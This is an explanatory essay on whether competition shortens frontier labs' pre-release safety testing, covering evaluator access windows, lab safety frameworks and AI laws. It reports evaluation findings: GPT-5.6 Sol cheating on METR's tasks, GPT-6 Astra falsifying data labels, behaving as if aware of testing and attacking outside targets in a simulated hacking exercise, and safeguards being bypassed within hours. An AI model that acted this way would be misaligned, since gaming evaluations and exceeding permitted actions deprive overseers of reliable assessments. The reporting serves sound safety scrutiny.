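OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, the same day Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*. SpaceXAI launched its Grok 4.5 model that week. The US government's limits on GPT-5.6 had given a federal centre weeks to test it further, and *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week* reports that OpenAI criticised the hold. Officials therefore influenced GPT-5.6's release date more than either rival did.

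That testing exposed a problem that OpenAI then needed time to repair. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found ways around GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards "within hours", and that OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release.

Of the other two companies, Meta released a lengthy safety report with Muse Spark 1.1, while SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 with minimal documentation, according to the podcast Last Week in AI (2026). The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken a California law that requires a transparency report. Competition that week can't explain the difference by itself, because Meta launched into the same market. Grok 3 had also come out without a system card, so the omission looks more like a habit.

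An approaching date doesn't always force a release. OpenAI kept to its date for GPT-4o, but in September 2026 it cancelled a model just before its developer conference, where a new model would have drawn the most attention.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was changing who did its testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company broke up its preparedness team, which had squeezed GPT-4o's evaluations into a week. If OpenAI's testing windows changed after that, the reorganisation could be a cause even if rivals launched at the same time. The release dates from September to November aren't enough to tell whether the reorganisation or rivals' launches were responsible.

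### Surprise, rumour or known date?

The table compares the cases with the most evidence about a lab's reaction.

| What the lab reacted to | How far it expected this | Effect on its release | Evidence that it tested less |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Google, 2022–23) | Popularity unexpected | Probably faster approval | Staff said they lacked time to study harms; no review dates |
| R1 (OpenAI, 2025) | Price and quality unexpected | Deep Research probably sooner | Some tests finished after paying users had access |
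| Gemini 3 (OpenAI, 2025) | Quality perhaps unexpected | Reported as earlier; OpenAI denies it | No known cut; some repairs postponed |
| Anthropic's chatbot (OpenAI, 2022) | Rumoured | Possibly up to four months sooner | None |
| Google I/O (OpenAI, 2024) | Date known, contents roughly known | Launch set for the day before | One "squeezed" week; request for more time refused |

The evidence of shortened testing is strongest for GPT-4o, the case that involved the least surprise. A member of the team that ran the tests admitted that they were squeezed, and no insider has publicly said the same about Deep Research or GPT-5.2. GPT-4o shows that a lab may cut its testing without being surprised, but one case isn't enough to show that expected launches usually shorten testing more than surprises do. Four of the five cases concern OpenAI, and reporters may have learned more about GPT-4o only because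 many of OpenAI's safety staff left that year and were willing to talk.

Rumours seem able to bring a release forward by a lot, since a lab that doesn't know a rival's date may feel it has to release immediately. With a known date, it only has to be ready by the day before. OpenAI used the known date in 2024 to book evaluators and arrange a fallback, which probably made its one week of testing more useful. But the date also gave managers a reason to refuse more time. After a surprise launch, a lab that delays another week may lose some customers but won't miss an event.

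## What do the records of testing time show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people describing a single launch. If rivals' launches regularly shorten testing, testing times should fall from one model to the next. Labs rarely publish how long they test their own models, but outside evaluators have given dates for their work on more than a dozen since 2023. The length of their access has varied without steadily declining, and there are no figures for the releases that a surprise launch is most likely to have rushed.

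### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but only days with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, and quotes one of them: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testers who had a week with o3 could easily have missed something similar.

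The sources blamed competition for the shorter tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. That pressure is constant and comes from several companies, so this explanation doesn't link the shorter tests to any one launch.

The sources also criticised the tests themselves. OpenAI had promised to test how dangerous a malicious user could make its models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on specialised data. The sources said it had done so only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are earlier versions of a model, instead of the versions it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient.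 Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a reasonable defence of shorter benchmark runs, since a program can mark thousands of answers overnight. It is a weaker defence against the complaint about fine-tuning, which takes new data and outside experts. The sources said OpenAI had skipped that work on newer models rather than sped it up.

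The comparison between six months and a few days also mixes two kinds of period. GPT-4's six months appear to cover the whole testing effort, while the "days" for o3 appear to be the time individual testers got. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, quotes OpenAI's statement that it began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but OpenAI didn't publish how long each expert had the model. OpenAI had tested an early version of o3 before putting it into Deep Research on 2 February 2025, and it released o3 itself on 16 April. Counted from the first tests to the release, as for GPT-4, o3's testing lasted at least ten weeks rather than a few days, though ten weeks would still be much less than six months.

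One outside evaluator had longer than a week to test o3. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, worked on it for 15 days according to OpenAI and for "only three weeks" according to METR. Neither explains the difference, which may depend on whether the count includes writing the report. METR was still unhappy with the time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" using only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

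An underestimate could have mattered because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed o3 below the "High" level in all three categories of danger, according to the company's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. Those categories include AI self-improvement, the one closest to METR's tests.

METR and the newspaper's sources could both be right. A lab may give a checkpoint in March to an organisation that tests software skills, and give the version with finished safeguards to specialists in biological weapons a few days before release. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's own team squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a week, while outside red-teamers had access to successive versions for about ten weeks before the launch.

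### The published figures

The table covers models for which a tester, a developer or a news report has given some indication of the time available for testing. Many of the figures come from miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model, spot-checked them and made corrections. Others come from METR's own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one of the latest figures. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an evaluator got no access before release. US CAISI is the new name of the American government's AI safety institute. "Missing" means that no public figure is known.

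| Model and release date | Tester | Length of access or testing | Recent rival launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | OpenAI and outside experts | About 6 months | Bard to trusted testers, 6 February | Financial Times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 10 weeks, inferred | Llama 3, 18 April | miclchen |
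| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | 1 week | Llama 3, 18 April | Washington Post |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Grok 2, 13 August | miclchen |
| o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | Outside researchers | At most 4 weeks, inferred | DeepSeek R1, 20 January | OpenAI's announcements |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Grok 3, 17 February | miclchen |
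| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | miclchen |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Llama 4, 5 April | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week | GPT-5, 7 August | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Gemini 3, 18 November | METR |
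| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 8 days; 1 week | Gemini 3, 18 November | miclchen |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Irregular and Apollo Research | Missing | Gemini 3, 18 November | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week | GPT-5.2, 11 December | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | miclchen |
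| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | METR | Missing | Grok 4.5, same week | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Claude Opus 5, 24 July | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, date missing | UK AISI | None before release | Missing | Ticong |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Missing | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | METR |

There is also no known figure for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Mythos 5, although Anthropic reports that METR tested Mythos 5.

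Even the published figures don't all measure the same thing. METR published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025, almost six weeks after the model's release, so METR's week of work may not have been the week before the release. Outside testers had a February checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", and Google first previewed the model to selected users in the middle of that month, so some of the testing probably took place after that. miclchen warns that testers who get access seven days before a launch may not have seven days to test, because they have to get their results to the lab before the release.

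### METR's access, model by model

METR's record of testing OpenAI's models is the longest published series for one evaluator and one lab. METR had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, two to three weeks with o3, four weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its testing time grew from September 2024 to August 2025, a period of intense competition in which R1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

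Six days with o1-preview were too few for METR to confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. Small changes to the scaffold raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had the smaller o1-mini for 12 days, but the o1-preview tests had to end on 9 September, three days before the release.

METR had six days with o1-preview before its release, four months before R1 came out. It had a week with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which was released the month after R1. Some people attribute the short GPT-4.5 window to R1, although it was a day longer than the o1-preview window.

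METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and used the time for a broader investigation. It sent OpenAI a list of questions about how the company had trained the model and whether anything might make the results misleading. It also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward". The four weeks came to 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. No other named outside evaluator in the table is known to have had that long.

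METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks before its release, but had at most one week to collect its main results. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the newer checkpoint was final. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, and OpenAI released the model on 19 November. Everything in METR's report dates from after the warning, except results it labels as coming from an early checkpoint.

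METR used the earlier days, when it had the first checkpoint, to look through failed runs by hand, and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving these out raised its estimate of the model's "time horizon" from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR judged that the correction didn't affect its conclusion about risk. It couldn't finish a fair comparison between its own scaffold and OpenAI's during the assessment, though preliminary results suggested that OpenAI's did worse.

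METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 with better access than it had for most earlier models, but how long it had for testing isn't public. METR could use the final checkpoint, a version without the usual refusals, and the model's full reasoning. Its main measurement still failed, because the model cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. Running the same tasks for more days would not have fixed this, though METR might have used the extra time to write tasks that are harder to cheat on.

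### Shorter access to Claude and Astra

UK AISI's access to Anthropic's models has shrunk. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 days with Claude Opus 4.5 and 3 working days with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Ticong, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this had caused concern in the British government.

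This looks more like the decline that the Financial Times described at OpenAI. But US CAISI had a week with each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so Anthropic didn't shorten every outside evaluator's access between those two models. The refusal over Mythos 5.1 also involved only one evaluator. Anthropic may have tested the model for as long as it tested its predecessors, or given other evaluators access.

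Because outside testers had only short access to Opus 4.6, Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment it had requested from one of them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. According to a passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken "a significant amount of time" to develop. Anthropic had described its arrangement with evaluators for Sonnet 4.5 the previous autumn as "fairly short notice".

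Apollo also had little time with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, Apollo tested the model for three days, and on two of them it could run the model at high volume and read the model's reasoning. That was enough time to run a simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of those runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, where Apollo's instructions explained the harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none.

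Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because testing time was limited and Astra had often written in its reasoning, in other runs, that it was being tested. It did so in about half of the samples at its highest effort setting. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo generated tens of thousands of results in three days, but that was not enough time to find out what they meant.

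UK AISI also tested Astra, for an unknown length of time. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. A similar question remained open, because UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model attacked only because it had noticed that the targets were fake. It was still running experiments to find out when OpenAI published the system card.

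Testers sometimes get the final version of a model too late to examine it, even when their overall access was long. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not check whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own external red-teaming confirmed the fix. SecureBio had 8 days with two earlier checkpoints of the model, so its tests could not show whether the final safeguards worked.

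### Did the latest rival launch shorten these windows?

A rival has almost always launched a model shortly before a given release, so such a launch doesn't by itself show why a testing window was short. GPT-4.5 came out three days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 two days after Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max one day after Gemini 3.

In several cases the rival launched too late to affect how long outside testers had. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, four days before Anthropic released Opus 4.1. It sent its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max four days before Gemini 3 came out. SecureBio finished its tests of GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, a week before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 (16 April, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*). These launches might still have shortened OpenAI's later internal checks.

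Claude Opus 4.5 is a better test case because Google released Gemini 3 during UK AISI's testing, five days after it began on 13 November 2025. The testing still lasted 8 days, at least as long as UK AISI had with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic may have planned for more than 8 days, but there is no sign that it ended the tests because of Gemini 3.

No testing times are public for the releases where a rival's surprise launch most plausibly shortened testing. OpenAI launched Deep Research within two weeks of R1 and has not said when the outside red-teaming took place. GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the "code red" memo, and no one has published how long Irregular or Apollo had access to it. The dates of Google's review of Bard are not public either. Outside testing of o3-mini probably ended before R1 appeared.

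The rest of the figures allow only a rough check for a general decline. They don't suggest that outside testing gets shorter after every surprise launch. R1 was the biggest surprise of the period they cover, yet METR had longer access to OpenAI's next two models with published figures than it had to o1-preview. A launch could still have led OpenAI to give METR fewer days than it had planned, since nobody has published those plans.

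### Smaller steps, reused tests and new partners

Less testing time may be appropriate for a smaller change. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a "low-risk incremental improvement", with a time horizon about 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's. METR could reuse its tasks, its methods and the questions it had already put to OpenAI, so two weeks may have given as much assurance as four weeks on GPT-5. This argument would be harder to make for the three days with Astra, because OpenAI describes that model as a significant step up in hacking ability and the first to reach its "Critical" level.

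However, evaluators can't always reuse old tests, because a model may improve so much that the tasks become too easy, or it may learn to recognise them. Evaluators then need more time, even if the new model is only a modest improvement for ordinary users. METR had this problem with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo had it with Astra's awareness of testing. A week of testing in 2026 may therefore have provided less assurance than a week in 2024.

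Evaluators also change the scope of their assessments. METR considered whether GPT-5 could sabotage work inside the lab, but left this question out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it did in half the time. METR attributes the omission to the difficulty of deciding which kinds of sabotage to cover, rather than to the shorter time. It also thought that a convincing assessment might need much deeper cooperation with the developer.

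Changes in who does the testing can distort the average too. METR lists no report done in partnership with a lab between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5. In place of METR, the table has SecureBio's 8 days with GPT-5.5. That is far less than METR's four weeks with GPT-5, but the two organisations test different things, and OpenAI might not have shortened either one's access. Even for a single model, GPT-5, one outside team spent two weeks on prompt injection, while Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had more than 70 experts working for several weeks.

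METR has also put some of its effort into reviews that are not tied to a launch date. In two exercises in 2026, it assessed the risks from AI systems that developers use internally. If more outside scrutiny takes this form, outsiders could get less access before launches but learn more than before. METR argues that evaluators cannot answer some questions in a traditional pre-release evaluation, such as whether training has taught a model to hide its misbehaviour, because doing so requires deep access to a lab's internal systems.

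### What better evidence would look like

Hill and Stein's study comes much closer to isolating the effect of competition. In it, biologists finished the most contested projects sooner and less well. Rushed and unhurried projects also differ in other ways, which makes them hard to compare. Hill and Stein therefore started by using what was already known about each protein to estimate how promising it looked before anyone had solved its structure.

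Researchers could measure the speed and quality of biologists' work because biologists deposit their structures in a shared archive, which records dates and applies the same objective quality measures to each one. They also had thousands of projects to compare, while a study of AI labs would have a few dozen launches at most. There is no agreed score for how well a lab tested a model, and the length of testers' access can't serve as one. METR, for example, had two weeks of access, but to a partly faulty checkpoint.

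The most useful part of the design is the comparison with publicly funded groups, whose job was to solve many structures and who had less to gain from publishing first. The quality of their work dropped less for promising proteins than everyone else's did. If those proteins were simply harder to work on, it should have dropped as much.

AI has no close equivalent of those groups. A university or a public institute may care less about launching first, but it rarely builds models as capable as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers could instead compare two products from one lab, if the lab released its test plans for both. A hospital tool sold under a long contract would lose few customers during a delay, while a general chatbot might lose many. If the lab cut its planned tests of the chatbot after a rival's launch but left the hospital tool's tests alone, competition would be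 a more likely cause than a company-wide change such as better automation.

Hill and Stein's main finding applies to AI only in that skilled people who care about their work can still do it less carefully when they fear being beaten. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a biologist who is beaten loses much of the credit for a discovery, while a lab that launches second can still win customers with a better or cheaper model. Biologists also don't have a government institute or a safety board that can object to publication.

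### How long the lab had with the results

Some of the dates also roughly show how long a lab had to act on what outsiders found. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release. OpenAI had METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 for six days, and METR's draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for five. SecureBio completed its work on GPT-5.5 two weeks before the model's release. OpenAI may have seen some findings earlier, during testing.

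GPT-5 no longer stands out by this measure. METR had more time with it than with any other model in the series, but OpenAI had the preliminary results for less than a week before launch. A serious finding on 1 August would have left little time to fix and retest the model unless OpenAI delayed the launch.

Under the STREAM standard, labs are meant to publish how long their own safety teams had with the results of chemical and biological tests. If they did, launches could be compared without relying on outside organisations to date their work. The comparison would still leave out tests of hacking and sabotage. It would also need each lab's originally planned release date, because five days with the results could be what the lab had always scheduled or what remained after a rival's launch.

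## Do safety policies and laws protect testing time when a rival launches?

Neither a lab's own published rules nor the law does much to protect testing time when a rival launches. Most of these rules concern the safeguards that a dangerous model needs, and a lab can satisfy them without testing for any particular number of days. The main exception is a voluntary European code that recommends a number of days.

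### OpenAI's competitor clause

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company change its requirements in response to rivals. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area such as biology or hacking, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of threat.

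OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions for using the clause. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the framework itself, OpenAI also promises to share information supporting its claim that its safeguards are more protective.

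Using the clause after a surprise launch could take weeks, because OpenAI would have to find out how dangerous the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, either by testing it or by relying on what the rival publishes. A lab that wants to respond to a launch within ten days would save more time by cutting its own tests than by using the clause.

The clause allows OpenAI to use weaker safeguards, such as a filter that blocks fewer harmful requests, but not to test less. Every model the framework covers must still go through automated capability tests before release, and the Safety Advisory Group must still review the results. A lower safeguard requirement could save time indirectly, because OpenAI could stop repairing and retesting sooner, as Google could have done with a lower pass mark for Bard.

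The fourth condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on the least careful lab's safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and OpenAI's scored 9 while a careless rival's scored 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 if it judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. If the rival then fell to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3, though its judgement about overall risk might stop it from going that far.

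Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", the danger that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't apply the four conditions to this judgement, so a rival's launch could make a borderline release look acceptable without OpenAI announcing any change.

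OpenAI could drop much of its slow testing without using the framework's competitor clause. The framework requires only automated tests for every covered model. Slower work, such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, takes place if the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, argues that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

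### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic once had a clause like OpenAI's. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how the exceptions to that commitment grew. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

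In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but it now only recommends security strong enough to keep foreign governments from stealing a model.

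Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. OpenAI's clause lets it relax strict requirements if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts with weaker requirements and promises more if its rivals are careful or far behind.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a release to do this? |
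|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

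The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or those linked to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. For less capable models, such as an ordinary new chatbot, only the third commitment applies, and it doesn't require a delay.

A rival's surprise launch could end Anthropic's promise to wait before releasing a highly capable model. Suppose Anthropic has such a model, believes that nobody else is close, and plans six weeks of work to show that the risk is contained. In the third week, a competitor releases an equally capable model. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so the first commitment lapses. The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every such competitor can make a convincing case that its model is safe. If the competitor has published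 almost nothing about safety, neither commitment requires Anthropic to finish the remaining three weeks.

Anthropic might finish them anyway. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even outside these situations. That leaves the decision to Anthropic's executives when they are under the most pressure to release.

Some of the policy's other rules concern timing, but they don't delay a launch. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months rather than with each release. It also publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. When a Risk Report requires outside review, Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days, but it doesn't promise to wait for them before releasing a model. If its argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals'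 models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This approval is a check on arguments about competitors, but it doesn't govern how many days Anthropic spends testing.

In 2024, Anthropic changed its rules to give testers more time. It had required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model, and it lengthened this to six months because teams on the shorter schedule had to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. The change relieved pressure from Anthropic's own schedule but set no minimum testing time for any single release.

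The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a looser version of the same idea. It says that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This wording is broad enough to cover testing as well as safeguards, and it has no conditions like OpenAI's, such as announcing the change or staying more protective than the rival.

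### Does stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies acting alone can't get the result they all prefer. The danger to society depends on every developer's models. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful lab will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. OpenAI has similarly argued for joint limits on AI capability because a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

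Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons. Its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests weren't enough to show that the models were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and by the time the studies ended, more powerful models were available. Some of the safeguards it had promised for future models might be impossible without government help. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause.

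The critics' main concern is that an exception for competitors weakens a safety promise under competitive pressure, which is when a company is most likely to want to break it. Williams and Freund write that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company acknowledges high risk but defends the release would attract less attention. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken theirs without adding the new Risk Reports.

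Still, Williams and Freund end up more positive than they began. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it state its limits honestly than make a promise it wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left both the promise and its escape clause in place, it would have been tempted to argue that each release added only a little risk, even when it added a lot. But they think Anthropic's reasoning commits it to pushing harder for regulation, since only governments can bind every developer.

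The collective action argument is much stronger for a long pause than for a few more weeks of testing. A lab that stops for a year to build better security could fall a full generation behind. A lab that adds two weeks of tests to every release can keep training its next model during the tests, so the delay stays at two weeks instead of growing with each release. The lab may lose some customers, but it will stay at the frontier. Neither company has published an argument that ordinary testing would make it lose its place there.

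No lab is publicly known to have used a competitor clause. OpenAI would have to announce using one, and hasn't. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab pauses and less careful ones take over, "has not yet arisen". However, Anthropic rewrote its promises because it expected that situation, and the rewrite affects more releases than a single use of the old exception would have.

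### The EU's 20 business days

The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and reduce any risks of large-scale harm they find. The Act doesn't specify how many days this should take. That number is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

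Under the Code's safety and security chapter, evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. This figure is guidance, so a company could argue that a particular test needs less time, for example if a program can run and mark it overnight.

The Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The first exception could cover many of the small updates that labs now release every month or two, but it would be hard to apply to a model like GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at hacking than earlier models.

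OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it can use other means to show that it complies.

There is little sign so far that the Code has lengthened outside testing. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 match the Code's 20 business days, but none of the published figures for later OpenAI and Anthropic models do. Both companies may still have followed the Code, because other evaluators may have had longer and the companies' own teams may have had the full 20 days.

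The Code might matter more now, because the European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act only in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. In the earlier model, the risk of a fine would raise H, the harm the lab itself expects to bear. But the Commission would have to show that the company's evaluations were inadequate under the Act, since giving an evaluator 12 days instead of 20 isn't an offence in itself.

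### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

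New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by the news site The Paypers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

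| Rule | Status | Minimum testing time | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | 20 business days as guidance for most evaluations | Evaluate risks before release, with outside evaluators in most cases |
| SB 53 (California) | Binding since January 2026 | None | Publish a framework, follow it and report on new models |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Binding from January 2027 | None | Publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
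| SB 315 (Illinois) | Binding from January 2027 | None known | Similar to the other two, plus annual audits from 2028 |

The deadlines in the state laws require a company to tell officials quickly after it discovers a serious incident. They don't stop it from releasing a model after three days of testing.

These laws could protect testing time if a company wrote a minimum into its framework. If a lab in California promised its evaluators 20 business days but gave them five, it would be breaking the law. A lab that had made no such promise could legally give them five, so the law gives cautious labs a reason to keep their promises vague.

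A lab could also change its framework after a rival's launch. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish and explain a significant change. Suppose a lab removes its 20-day testing minimum the day after a surprise launch and releases its own model a week later. The public might not learn about the change until three weeks after the release. The lab would still have to justify the change, and state officials could question whether it had followed its framework, but customers would already be using the model.

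The fines are small compared with what a delay might cost. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a week's delay costs lab B $10 million, so even the maximum fine for one violation would be less than the cost of one day's delay. Bad publicity and lawsuits could cost much more and are probably the stronger deterrents.

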